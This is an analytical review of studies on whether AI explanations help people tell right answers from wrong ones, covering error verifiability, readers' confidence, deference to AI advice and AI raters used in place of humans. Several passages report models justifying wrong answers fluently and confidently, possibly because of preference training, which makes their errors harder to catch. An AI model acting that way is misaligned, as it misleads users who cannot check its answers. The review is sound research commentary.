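This is why the slips gave a physicist 0.24 bits per answer and a novice none. The physicist can use the rule "if the text treats velocity as conserved, the answer is wrong", and the novice can't. If someone adds a correction beside each slip, such as "collisions conserve momentum, not velocity", the novice can use the rule "if there is a correction, the answer is wrong" and gets the full 0.24 bits. The physicist gains nothing from the corrections. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the general point that processing creates no new information but can make existing information more usable.

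A text that is informative on average can still mislead about a particular answer. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure that applies to single cases and can be negative. Finding no slip makes the physicist more confident in an answer. For the 18 answers in 100 that are wrong but contain no slip, that added confidence is misplaced, so the text scores −0.55 bits.

Usable information also assumes that readers pick the best rule they can apply, which requires some knowledge of how texts relate to correct answers. Guo and colleagues consider a reader who lacks this knowledge and so has no grounds for judging either the answer or the explanation. The explanation can help this reader only if it directly conveys something about the truth, such as the probability that the answer is right. Many people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject are probably in nearly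 the same position.

Readers who reason imperfectly can also be worse off after reading an informative text. Amin and colleagues analyse people who treat overlapping evidence as independent. Suppose a claim is 50% likely to be true and a newspaper article raises this to 60%. With a payoff of 1 for accepting a true claim and −2 for accepting a false one, the reader should reject it. A chatbot then supports the claim on the basis of the same article. A reader who counts this as separate evidence will be 69% sure, accept the claim and lose 0.20 points on average. For an ideal reader, the value of information is never negative, because the reader can always ignore it. For real readers, Amin and colleagues subtract the loss from misusing a signal from its marginal value, and the result can be negative.

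### Three quantities

Guo and colleagues turn the theory into three quantities that researchers can estimate. To see how they differ, suppose the warning sign is the only clue to whether an answer is right, and an ideal reader would find it without help. The sign appears in 12 of 100 answers. Without an explanation, people notice it in 3 of those 12 and accept the other 97 answers. With an explanation, they notice it in 9.

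| Quantity | Comparison | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | An ideal reader with all the clues, against one who knows only the base rate | 0.34 − 0.10 = 0.24 |
| Human-complementary value | An ideal reader with all the clues, against one who sees only what people decided without the explanation | 0.34 − 0.16 = 0.18 |
| Behavioural value | People with the explanation, against people without it | 0.28 − 0.16 = 0.12 |

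The theoretic value doesn't depend on the explanation. It shows whether there is room for an explanation to improve decisions. If it is close to zero, even a perfect explanation couldn't help much.

The second quantity is calculated by giving an ideal reader people's decisions, so that a badly chosen threshold doesn't count as missing information. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, half the answers were right, and readers of reasoning traces accepted 75% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. If they gained 1 point for accepting a right answer and lost 2 for accepting a wrong one, they would lose an average of 0.17 points per answer. An ideal reader who knew only their decisions would reject every answer and lose nothing, because the answers they accepted were only 58% likely to be right. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025)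 uses a similar comparison to measure what AI predictions add to human decisions and what human decisions add to AI predictions.

Guo and colleagues' medical example uses hospital records and chest X-rays from patients who may have a heart problem. A doctor decides whether to order an invasive biopsy, which scores 1 point if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. Not ordering one scores 0.5, so a biopsy is worthwhile if the disease is more than 50% likely. The patient information raises an ideal reader's score by about 0.12 points, roughly a quarter of the score without it, so explanations have some room to help.

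The researchers trained a model to predict the disease from the X-rays and generated four kinds of explanation. Two, called LIME and SHAP, score how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. The other two show a similar patient for whom the model made either the same prediction or a different one. On their own, the similar patients were more informative about the disease than the scores, but all four explanations were far less useful than the patient information, so a doctor would still have to study the X-ray.

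The "human" decisions in this example came from a simple rule that used labels from radiology reports, with no doctors involved. Their human-complementary value was again about 0.12, which implies that they were almost useless to an ideal reader. Either the reports leave out most of what matters here, or the rule is a poor substitute for a doctor. The example illustrates the calculation but provides little evidence about what explanations could add to a doctor's judgement.

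Guo and colleagues reanalysed two older experiments in which real people made the decisions. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points when the researchers highlighted the words that mattered most to the model, by 8 when they showed similar reviews, and by 7 when they highlighted random words. The margins of error overlap, so much of the improvement may have had nothing to do with what the explanations revealed. In the other experiment, participants judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations contained almost no information that people's decisions didn't already reflect, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points.

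These benchmarks are hard to estimate for text because almost every text is unique, so an "ideal reader" fitted to a set of texts could memorise which ones go with which outcome. Guo and colleagues avoid this by sorting similar texts into groups and giving the ideal reader only each text's group. The benchmark then depends on the grouping, and a person who notices a detail the grouping doesn't capture could beat it.

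### Error verifiability

Anyone with an answer key and some raters can use a simpler measure. Zhu and colleagues call it *error verifiability*: how far the supporting text lets a reader judge correctly whether the answer is right. They first get a verdict on each answer without its justification. The answer is right or wrong, and so is this first verdict, which gives four cells. They then get a verdict with the justification, work out the share of correct verdicts in each cell, and average the four shares:

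$$v_{\mathrm{bal}}=\tfrac14\,(v_{\mathrm{FP}}+v_{\mathrm{TN}}+v_{\mathrm{FN}}+v_{\mathrm{TP}})$$

The table explains the abbreviations and gives the scores of two raters who learn nothing from the justifications.

| Cell | Answer | First verdict | Accepts everything | Repeats the first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP | Wrong | Accept | 0 | 0 |
| TN | Wrong | Reject | 0 | 1 |
| FN | Right | Reject | 1 | 0 |
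| TP | Right | Accept | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Accepting everything scores 0.5 however accurate the model is, because half the weight is on wrong answers. Rejecting everything scores 0.5 too.

The equal weights also mean that a cell with three answers counts as much as a cell with 150, whatever the stakes, so the score doesn't measure the value of information. If a model gets 98% of 200 questions right, half the score depends on about four wrong answers.

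To find out how people use justifications, Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of spotting errors in mathematical solutions. Each judged 16 answers to competition problems without a calculator or scratch paper, and half of the answers came with a justification. The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% of the time with them. This suggests that justifications didn't help much, but a difference of about four judgements out of some 150 in each condition is no evidence that they did harm.

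These students weren't lay readers, and many could probably solve the problems or check the answers without an explanation. The researchers also used AI verdicts to define the four cells and chose equal numbers of answers from each, so the students' 80.9% is roughly a balanced score of 0.81. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that verifiability was poor for human raters too.

### More accurate models with less visible errors

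For everything else, the raters were three small AI models: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They judged answers from seven other models on five sets of questions. The more accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because the raters missed those models' errors. The table shows this for four of the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers first accepted, then caught | Wrong answers first rejected, still rejected | Balanced score |
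|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 56.3% | 47.9% | 84.4% | 0.654 |
| Grok-4 | 71.6% | 7.3% | 19.8% | 0.539 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.1% | 16.6% | 35.3% | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 5.2% | 27.5% | 0.563 |

When the raters had rejected one of Grok-4's wrong answers shown alone, they accepted it 80% of the time after seeing the justification. The procedure may explain part of this, because the raters could write out some reasoning before judging an answer shown alone but had to give an immediate verdict when they saw the justification.

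The models also got different questions wrong. A stronger model gets the easier questions right, so its errors are likely to be on questions that the raters find difficult too. Its justifications could therefore be harder to fault even if they were no more persuasive than a weaker model's. Whether the cause is harder questions or more persuasive justifications, a user who can't follow the subject faces fewer errors, but those errors are harder to see. One exception was Llama 4 Maverick on competition mathematics, where it was right 90% of the time and still had the highest score of the seven models, 0.833.

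Zhu and colleagues also followed two small models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through their training. Between the first and last stage, the balanced score rose by 0.05 to 0.13 in all eight combinations of model and question set. That looks better than their conclusion that verifiability changed little while accuracy rose sharply. Most of the gain in the balanced score came from raters becoming better at recognising right answers. For wrong answers, the average of the two cells rose slightly in five combinations and fell in three.

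One stage of training teaches a model to prefer the kind of response that evaluators choose. On primary-school mathematics, raters later caught 72% of Tulu's initially accepted wrong answers before this stage, and 60% after it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made wrong answers more fluent and so more convincing. But Tulu's accuracy also rose from 66% to 82% at this stage, so the errors that were easier to catch may simply have disappeared.

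### Two ways of rewriting that raised the score

Zhu and colleagues then rewrote the justifications without changing the answers. Using numbered steps, a formal style or shorter wording gave inconsistent results overall, but each lowered the score for every model on the primary-school problems. Making only the answers in which the models were least confident sound uncertain worked no better than making all of them sound uncertain, because the models' confidence was too poor an indicator of which answers were wrong.

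Both methods that worked gave the rewriting model more information. In *reflect-and-rephrase*, the model looks for disagreements between the answer and several other attempts at the same question, then rewrites the justification to show which steps are doubtful. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08 in mathematics but had no consistent effect on factual questions. When a model gets a fact wrong, its other attempts may well repeat the error.

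For factual questions, *oracle-rephrase* splits the justification into claims and has a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each one. The rewritten text has a note next to any claim that the checker found false or couldn't verify. Scores rose by 0.03 to 0.09. In the best case, for Llama 3.1 on MMLU, raters caught 51% of the initially accepted wrong answers, up from 29%.

This fits the theory. Changing the style can only make existing clues easier to use, and a fluent explanation of a wrong answer may contain few. The checker adds clues that most readers couldn't have found. But anyone with a stronger model could also ask it the original question, which might be simpler than having it annotate a weaker model's answer.

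The gains are also small compared with other variation in the results. On the primary-school problems, Tulu's unmodified justifications score 0.839, 0.788 and 0.757 in different parts of the paper. Reflect-and-rephrase raised the last figure to 0.805. Scores rose for all three models tested, which is somewhat reassuring, but the exact sizes of the gains are not very reliable.

### AI raters in place of people

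If an AI rater separates right from wrong answers better with a text than without it, the text contains clues that the rater can use. People may not be able to use those clues. Hong and Roth found that explanations helped language models predict GPT-4's answers far more than they helped volunteers. People may also notice clues that the AI rater misses.

Zhu and colleagues justify using AI raters by pointing to their agreement with the students. They measure it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.50 for answers with justifications, which they call high. But two raters who are both usually right will often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. The students were right 80.9% of the time and the AI raters 84.8%, so on a balanced set of answers, independent mistakes would give a kappa of about 0.43. For answers without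 justifications, independent mistakes would give 0.47, and the measured kappa was 0.48. The agreement is therefore very little evidence that the same texts fool people and AI raters, as they would need to if AI raters are to substitute for human readers.

Using several AI raters doesn't solve this. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to detect AI-generated images. Correctness on each image correlated strongly between models (0.66 to 0.84) but only weakly between models and people (0.26 to 0.34). At a correlation of 0.75, averaging four raters reduces error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones would. The correlations may be different for text, but three AI raters from different companies shouldn't count as three separate readers without checking whether they make the same errors.

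AI raters can also have very different acceptance thresholds from people. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared simulated users with published results from 50 people. Participants saw the start of an AI's answer, worded with strong, moderate or weak certainty, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. These are the shares who relied on answers about philosophy:

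| Wording | People | Qwen 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong certainty | 89.1% | 0.0% | 29.7% | 97.4% |
| Moderate certainty | 52.7% | 1.9% | 23.5% | 98.1% |
| Weak certainty | 6.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 73.4% |

Larger models came closer, but the best was still off by an average of 22.5 percentage points across five subjects. Its predictions of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no differences gave an error of only 4.6. Wang and Hu conclude that these models can't replace human measurements. They tested only fairly old models that anyone can download, so the best current ones may do better. AI models used as judges can also differ from people. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), AI judges and people mostly agreed about whether explanations of software failures covered the causes, but the AI judges rated about 90% of the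 explanations brief enough, compared with 58% for people.

Some findings about explanations come from AI raters alone. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that fluent explanations of electricity forecasts didn't help GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the explanations, judge the forecasts. When the researchers fed the forecasting model distorted data, the AI raters recognised 30% of its forecasts as unreliable without an explanation and 15% with one. The researchers tested no people, so their suggestion that people would plausibly be misled even more is a guess. People and AI raters responded differently in Zhu and colleagues' study, where justifications raised the accuracy of AI raters that had to answer immediately from 55% to 85% but made almost no difference to the students' accuracy.

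AI raters may be more useful for comparing explanations than for estimating how many people will accept an answer. If people score 60% with one explanation and 70% with another, a model that scores 20 points too high on both will still rank them correctly. But if it scores 25 points too high on the first and 10 too high on the second, it will reverse the order. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested how closely 14 models' rankings matched people's, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using adaptations of five published human studies. The models' rankings of the explanations had an average correlation of 0.65 with people's, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

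Three of the five studies had only three conditions to rank, and half of all possible orders of three things correlate with the correct one at 0.5 or more. A good result for one model in one of these studies is therefore weak evidence. All 14 models had a positive average correlation, but they may share biases. They did worse where people's results differed little between conditions. One task was no use for testing explanations because the models did so well without help. Kenny and colleagues recommend using AI raters to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

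Even a correct ranking of explanations can misstate how much better one is than another. *EuroExec* (2026) found that an AI judge's scores for business advice correlated better with human scores than people's scores did with each other, but the judge exaggerated the differences by rating the best systems too highly and the worst too harshly. The 0.09 gain from oracle-rephrase could likewise be smaller with human readers, or larger if they rely on the notes more than the AI raters did. Zhu and colleagues tested neither rewriting method on people.

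## How explanations change readers' confidence in an answer

An explanation can make readers more confident in an answer without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. To measure both, Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right, and compared these estimates with probabilities taken from the model.

### The model's confidence and the reader's

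As a language model writes, it gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and rescaled them to add up to one. If C had the highest probability, at 46%, C was the model's answer and 46% was its confidence.

Open questions have no fixed list of options, so the researchers measured the model's confidence in another way. GPT-4o mini first answered a trivia question, typically in two words. The researchers then showed it the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence. Participants saw the questions, answers and explanations, but not the confidence scores.

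The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. For each of the first two models, they picked 350 of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, spread roughly evenly over the model's levels of confidence. They chose 336 of 5,000 trivia questions in the same way. As a result, the models were often wrong:

| Model | Questions | Model's accuracy | Model's AUC | Readers' AUC |
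|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance, which is an AUC of 0.5, at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, with a calibration error of about 0.29 for GPT-3.5's answers.

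The gap doesn't show whether readers missed clues in the explanations or the explanations contained few clues. A model that was 46% sure could explain its choice in the same assured tone as one that was 95% sure. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Developers train models on human preferences, and people tend to like long, detailed explanations. Also, once a model has given an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it. The experiments didn't test either idea.

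### Longer explanations

In a second set of experiments, the researchers prompted the models to say they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of their actual confidence. The explanations for each level of certainty came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The third kind had about nine words and gave only the answer and the level of certainty, as in "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

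Readers had less confidence in answers with hedged wording. They had the most confidence in answers with long explanations, less in those with short ones, and the least in those with none. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the evidence for no difference was about four times as strong as the evidence for some difference. Both AUCs are lower than in the first experiments, probably because readers were responding to statements of certainty that were unrelated to whether the answer was right.

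The comparison with the nine-word replies isolates the effect of the explanation. Those replies already gave readers the answer and the model's stated certainty, so any further rise in confidence came from the explanation's reasons or its length. Steyvers and colleagues favour length as the cause and say readers processed the explanations shallowly. Readers may instead have thought about the reasons but not known enough to find fault with them.

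### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If hedges lower readers' confidence, a model could help readers by hedging only when it is unsure. The researchers tested this in a simulation with estimates they had already collected. Different participants had seen the same answer with different levels of stated certainty. The researchers set two cut-offs for the model's confidence. For answers below the lower cut-off, they kept only the estimates of participants who had read "not sure". For answers between the cut-offs, they kept only those of participants who had read "somewhat sure", and for answers above the higher cut-off, only those of participants who had read "sure".

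In the remaining estimates, readers were better calibrated than readers of the default explanations and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for the second improvement was strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and moderate for PaLM 2. The results didn't depend much on the exact cut-off points.

Nobody in the study used a model that hedged in this way. Someone who did might learn to take its hedges more seriously or stop noticing them. Wording matched to the model's probabilities also can't be more informative than the probabilities themselves. With an AUC of about 0.75, these models assigned the wrong answer more confidence in about a quarter of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so some wrong answers would still come with "I am sure".

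### Why better judgement didn't lead to better answers

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants judged the model's answer and then chose their own. They chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, the model was right in 39% of cases. That implies it was right in about 52% of the cases where they agreed, so participants had some sense of which answers to doubt. But the answers they chose instead were right only 33% of the time, which left them one or two percentage points less accurate than the model.

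Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make readers' answers more accurate either. This is to be expected when readers don't know the subject, because even if they learn that A is probably wrong, they still don't know whether to choose B, C or D.

Matched wording could help readers a great deal if they can look answers up, because it would show them which ones to check. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and looking it up always works but deducts 0.2 points. Readers should keep an answer that is 90% likely to be right, because it earns 0.9 points on average and looking it up would earn only 0.8. They should look up an answer that is 40% likely to be right, because that raises the average from 0.4 points to 0.8. The experiment didn't let participants look answers up, so it provides little evidence about how useful the wording would be to someone with a search engine.

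### What would change with a more accurate model

The three models date from 2022 to 2024, and current models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. Readers' overconfidence is the result most likely to change, because readers could be underconfident in a very accurate model without judging any single answer differently. For example, an average confidence of 80% would be 25 points too high for a model that is right 55% of the time and 15 points too low for one that is right 95% of the time.

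Readers won't necessarily get better at telling right answers from wrong ones as the answers become more accurate. The AUC, which measures this ability, compares right answers with wrong ones, so it doesn't rise just because there are fewer wrong ones. It could fall if the remaining mistakes are harder to spot, as Zhu and colleagues found with AI raters. The effect of length won't necessarily change either, because readers gave longer explanations more credit without being able to tell whether the answers were right.

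The benefit of matching an explanation's wording to a new model's confidence depends on how well that confidence distinguishes the model's remaining mistakes from its correct answers, which accuracy alone doesn't determine. Overruling a more accurate model would probably do more harm. If lay readers' replacement answers are right 33% of the time, overruling the model lowers accuracy on those questions by 6 percentage points when the model would have been right 39% of the time, but would lower it by 47 points if the model would have been right 80% of the time.

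### Following right and wrong advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured what people do with an AI's answer when they can also work it out themselves. Participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

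In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model give a short explanation with either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random. Participants consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

The second figure, 80%, overstates how often the AI misled people, because people working alone got only 45.8% of the puzzles right and the AI's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of themselves. The change in accuracy is a better measure of its influence. Wrong advice lowered accuracy to 31.5%, a drop of 14.3 points across all the puzzles, including those where people ignored the chatbot. If the chatbot affected only people who consulted it, accuracy fell by about 27 points when they did. So of every 80 wrong answers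 that people followed, roughly 27 replaced a right answer, and most of the others would have been wrong anyway. Right advice raised accuracy to 71.0%, which by the same calculation is a gain of about 46 points when people consulted the chatbot.

Two further experiments varied the conditions. The last column is the difference between the first two columns and measures how well people distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice.

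| Condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

The time limit had no clear effect on this difference, since the change could be due to chance. A bonus for each right answer, together with immediate feedback, had a large effect. Because participants got both or neither, the experiment can't show which mattered more. People who had to solve a puzzle without the AI also did much better with the bonus and feedback (64.2% against 42.4%), so those given wrong advice may have rejected it mainly because they were solving the puzzles themselves.

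Access to the AI made people more confident. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 77.0% with access and 65.3% without. In the third, participants rated each answer separately, and they were no less confident when the AI was wrong than when it was right. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". People who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often, and those who did better on a short reasoning test followed it less. But the researchers counted every wrong answer that matched the AI's as surrender, so their count includes people who thought the puzzle through and made the same mistake.

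### Fewer "I don't know" answers

A reader can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone got the same six questions about details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would get the questions wrong.

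In the first experiment, people left 36% of the questions unanswered or wrote something like "I don't know" when they had no AI, compared with 6% when they could ask the AI. In the second experiment, the figure dropped from 44% to 3%. The model sometimes failed to respond, so in all experiments after the first, the researchers used answers they had recorded earlier. For instance, when the question was which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, a participant might be told that it was a boar, a crocodile or a wolf, with a sentence or so of supporting detail.

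The last three experiments added a financial incentive for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In the last experiment, the AI's answers appeared automatically.

| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
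| Third, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The fall in "I don't know" answers is large and appears in every experiment. Marcoccia and colleagues attribute it to mere access to AI advice, but participants usually read the advice. In the third experiment, those without a financial incentive asked for it on an average of 5.4 of the six questions. Those with money at stake asked somewhat less often (4.9 times) and got more answers right. In the fourth experiment, where participants could avoid any loss by answering "I don't know" every time, those with AI still lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for those without it.

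In the third experiment, when no money was at stake, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. "I don't know" answers probably lowered the average without AI, but not by much. Even if everyone who gave one rated their confidence at zero, the remaining answers would average only about 36.

The fall in right answers is harder to interpret because the marking was generous. "A car" counted as a right answer to which vehicle a character called Monica drives, and green, brown and blue were all accepted for the turtle. Someone who had never seen either film could therefore guess two of the six answers, more than the average participant got right without AI. A participant who might have written "a car" could instead copy the AI's "Fiat 500", which is more specific and wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people gave up answers they knew or could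 have reached, but some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

Some of the recorded advice was at least partly right. One of the three answers about the turtle was "green", and one answer about a football team's uniform correctly gave the main colour as white but said the trim was blue instead of red. Someone who copied all the advice would have scored between 6% and 11%, depending on how strictly the markers treated the trim. Participants with AI and no money at stake scored 9.2% on average, so they seem to have contributed very little of their own.

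### Whether deferring to the AI is reasonable

People who follow wrong advice may still be behaving sensibly. If a chatbot has been right nine times out of ten, someone who can't check its next answer has good reason to follow it, even though some answers will be wrong. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results can't be explained in this way, because the AI was almost always wrong. But the participants didn't know which model had produced the answers or that the researchers had picked questions it would fail, and nobody told them how they were doing. Three leading models from other companies, including GPT-5.5, often got the same questions right, apart from the one about Monica's vehicle. A participant used to such models had good reason to expect useful answers.

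The payments make it possible to check whether people's answers made sense given their beliefs. Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering paid off on average whenever the answer was more likely right than wrong. Those who had access to AI and money at stake were 73.5% confident on average. At that level of confidence it made sense to answer, which explains why they almost never said "I don't know". Their mistake was overestimating the AI's accuracy on obscure visual details. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test an AI that is usually right. With such an AI, a similar fall in "I don't know" answers would be an improvement.

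A larger loss for wrong answers would better test whether people defer too much. If a wrong answer cost 90 cents, people should answer only when they are more than 90% sure. Someone who was 73.5% confident but still used the AI's answer every time would be making a clear mistake, given their own confidence.

The objection applies differently to the puzzles, because people could check those answers. If the ball costs 10 cents, for example, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20. This made wrong advice easier to detect, and with a bonus and feedback people rejected it 42% of the time instead of 20%. But even without these, deferring to the AI didn't lower accuracy overall. Although half of the AI's answers were wrong, people with access to it in the first experiment got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% for people working alone. Their confidence is harder to defend,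 because it exceeded their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with about 20 points for people working alone.

Steyvers and colleagues found that readers were more confident in longer replies. A model's good record justifies this only if its longer replies have been right more often. Otherwise, it supports the same confidence in a nine-word reply as in a 115-word one. Readers may have learned from human writers to expect longer replies to be more accurate, but the length of these models' replies depended on the prompt.

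The philosophy paper *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a "total evidence" account, in which people weigh an AI's view along with everything else they know. It warns against both blind deference and irrational scepticism. A novice may have little else to weigh, so this can come close to simply following the AI. Someone who has seen a film, for example, should give less weight to an AI's answer about it.

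Some people defer too little to AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI systems. They failed to take correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped. When they started with a correct answer, they switched to a wrong one 1.7% of the time. Agreement strongly influenced the teams. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct advice 64.5% of the time. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct one more than 10% of the time. The features of explanations that people trusted also differed from those that predicted whether the AI was right.

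### What explanations add to decisions

The results from the puzzles and film questions don't show what the explanations contributed, because the researchers didn't compare answers with explanations to answers alone. The largest attempt to find out is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covers 370 effect sizes, or comparisons of performance, from 106 experiments in 74 papers. One experiment can produce several effect sizes because it can have several conditions and measures.

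People with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. Over all the experiments, the combination beat the better of the two when that was the people, and fell short of it when that was the AI. In one set of experiments, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. People using the AI reached 69%, so they would have done better to follow it every time. For classifying pictures of birds, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

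This supports deferring to an AI that is more accurate than its user. It also suggests why lay readers find it hard to choose when to defer. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI, although their analysis doesn't test this directly.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to performance, and they suggest that researchers give both less attention. That seems too strong, because the result comes partly from comparing experiments with different tasks and participants, and their results varied so much that a modest benefit or harm could easily be missed. The papers they reviewed all appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so few of them can provide much evidence about today's chatbots. Explanations in this older research often just highlighted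 the words or parts of an image that had influenced the AI, which is very different from a paragraph of argument.

Explanations can also change how much readers trust an AI without changing their average accuracy. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. If half of an AI's answers are right and an explanation makes people accept 10 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong ones, they gain as many correct decisions as they lose, so their accuracy stays the same although they trust the AI more.

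## How the reader's own knowledge changes the judgement

A physicist can see that GPT-3.5's explanation about the carts is wrong. Someone who knows a lot about language models but no physics can't see the error, though they may know not to trust the model's "I am sure".

A reader who knows the subject can recognize that a particular answer is wrong. Knowing about AI systems mostly corrects how much weight a reader gives to features that right and wrong answers share, such as a confident tone. A reader who learns how often a model sounds confident when it is wrong will stop being too sure of its confident answers. But they will lower their confidence in all of these answers equally, so they become better calibrated without getting better at picking out the wrong ones.

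Some knowledge of AI helps readers judge individual answers. For instance, a reader may realise that their question left out necessary information, or may ask it again in a new conversation to see whether the answer changes.

### Explanations that let the reader check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. Improvement here means *complementary performance*, in which a person with AI help does better than either the person or the AI alone.

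Their main example is a maze. An AI is asked whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and it says yes and highlights one. Finding a path may take a long time, but anyone can follow the highlighted one and see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, the explanation is wrong, although the maze might still have another path. If the AI is instead asked which of three exits is nearest, highlighting a path to the exit it recommends is much less useful, because the reader would still have to find the shortest paths to the other two.

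The same style of explanation can let readers verify an answer in one task but not in another. If a trusted encyclopedia says that Einstein was born in Ulm, highlighting that sentence is enough to confirm his birthplace. Highlighting the compliments in a film review isn't enough to confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may end by calling the film terrible.

On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. A list of all the weights in a large model would be faithful, but nobody could use it to check an answer. Claude's unfaithful account of carrying the 1 is far more useful.

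Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In the five tasks where they did, people with AI help outperformed both people alone and AI alone. Another 21 tasks had explanations that didn't allow verification, and showed no such gain. The remaining three showed a gain without verification, but Fok and Weld discount them because people did just as well with only the AI's recommendation and a confidence score.

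This match between theory and results is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because the results were already published when Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification. For example, they counted written reasons as allowing readers to verify trivia answers, but not answers to logic problems.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on logic problems from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. People who saw only the AI's predictions agreed with it in 62.5% of the cases where it was right, and found the right answer themselves in 27.5% of the cases where it was wrong. With explanations by a language model, these rates rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. The AI's own accuracy, inferred from these figures, was 60%, so people with explanations clearly beat it.

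The theory may still hold, because these explanations seem to have allowed verification. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, and a careful reader can follow the argument without special knowledge. But the theory doesn't predict much if we reclassify an explanation as allowing verification only after it has worked.

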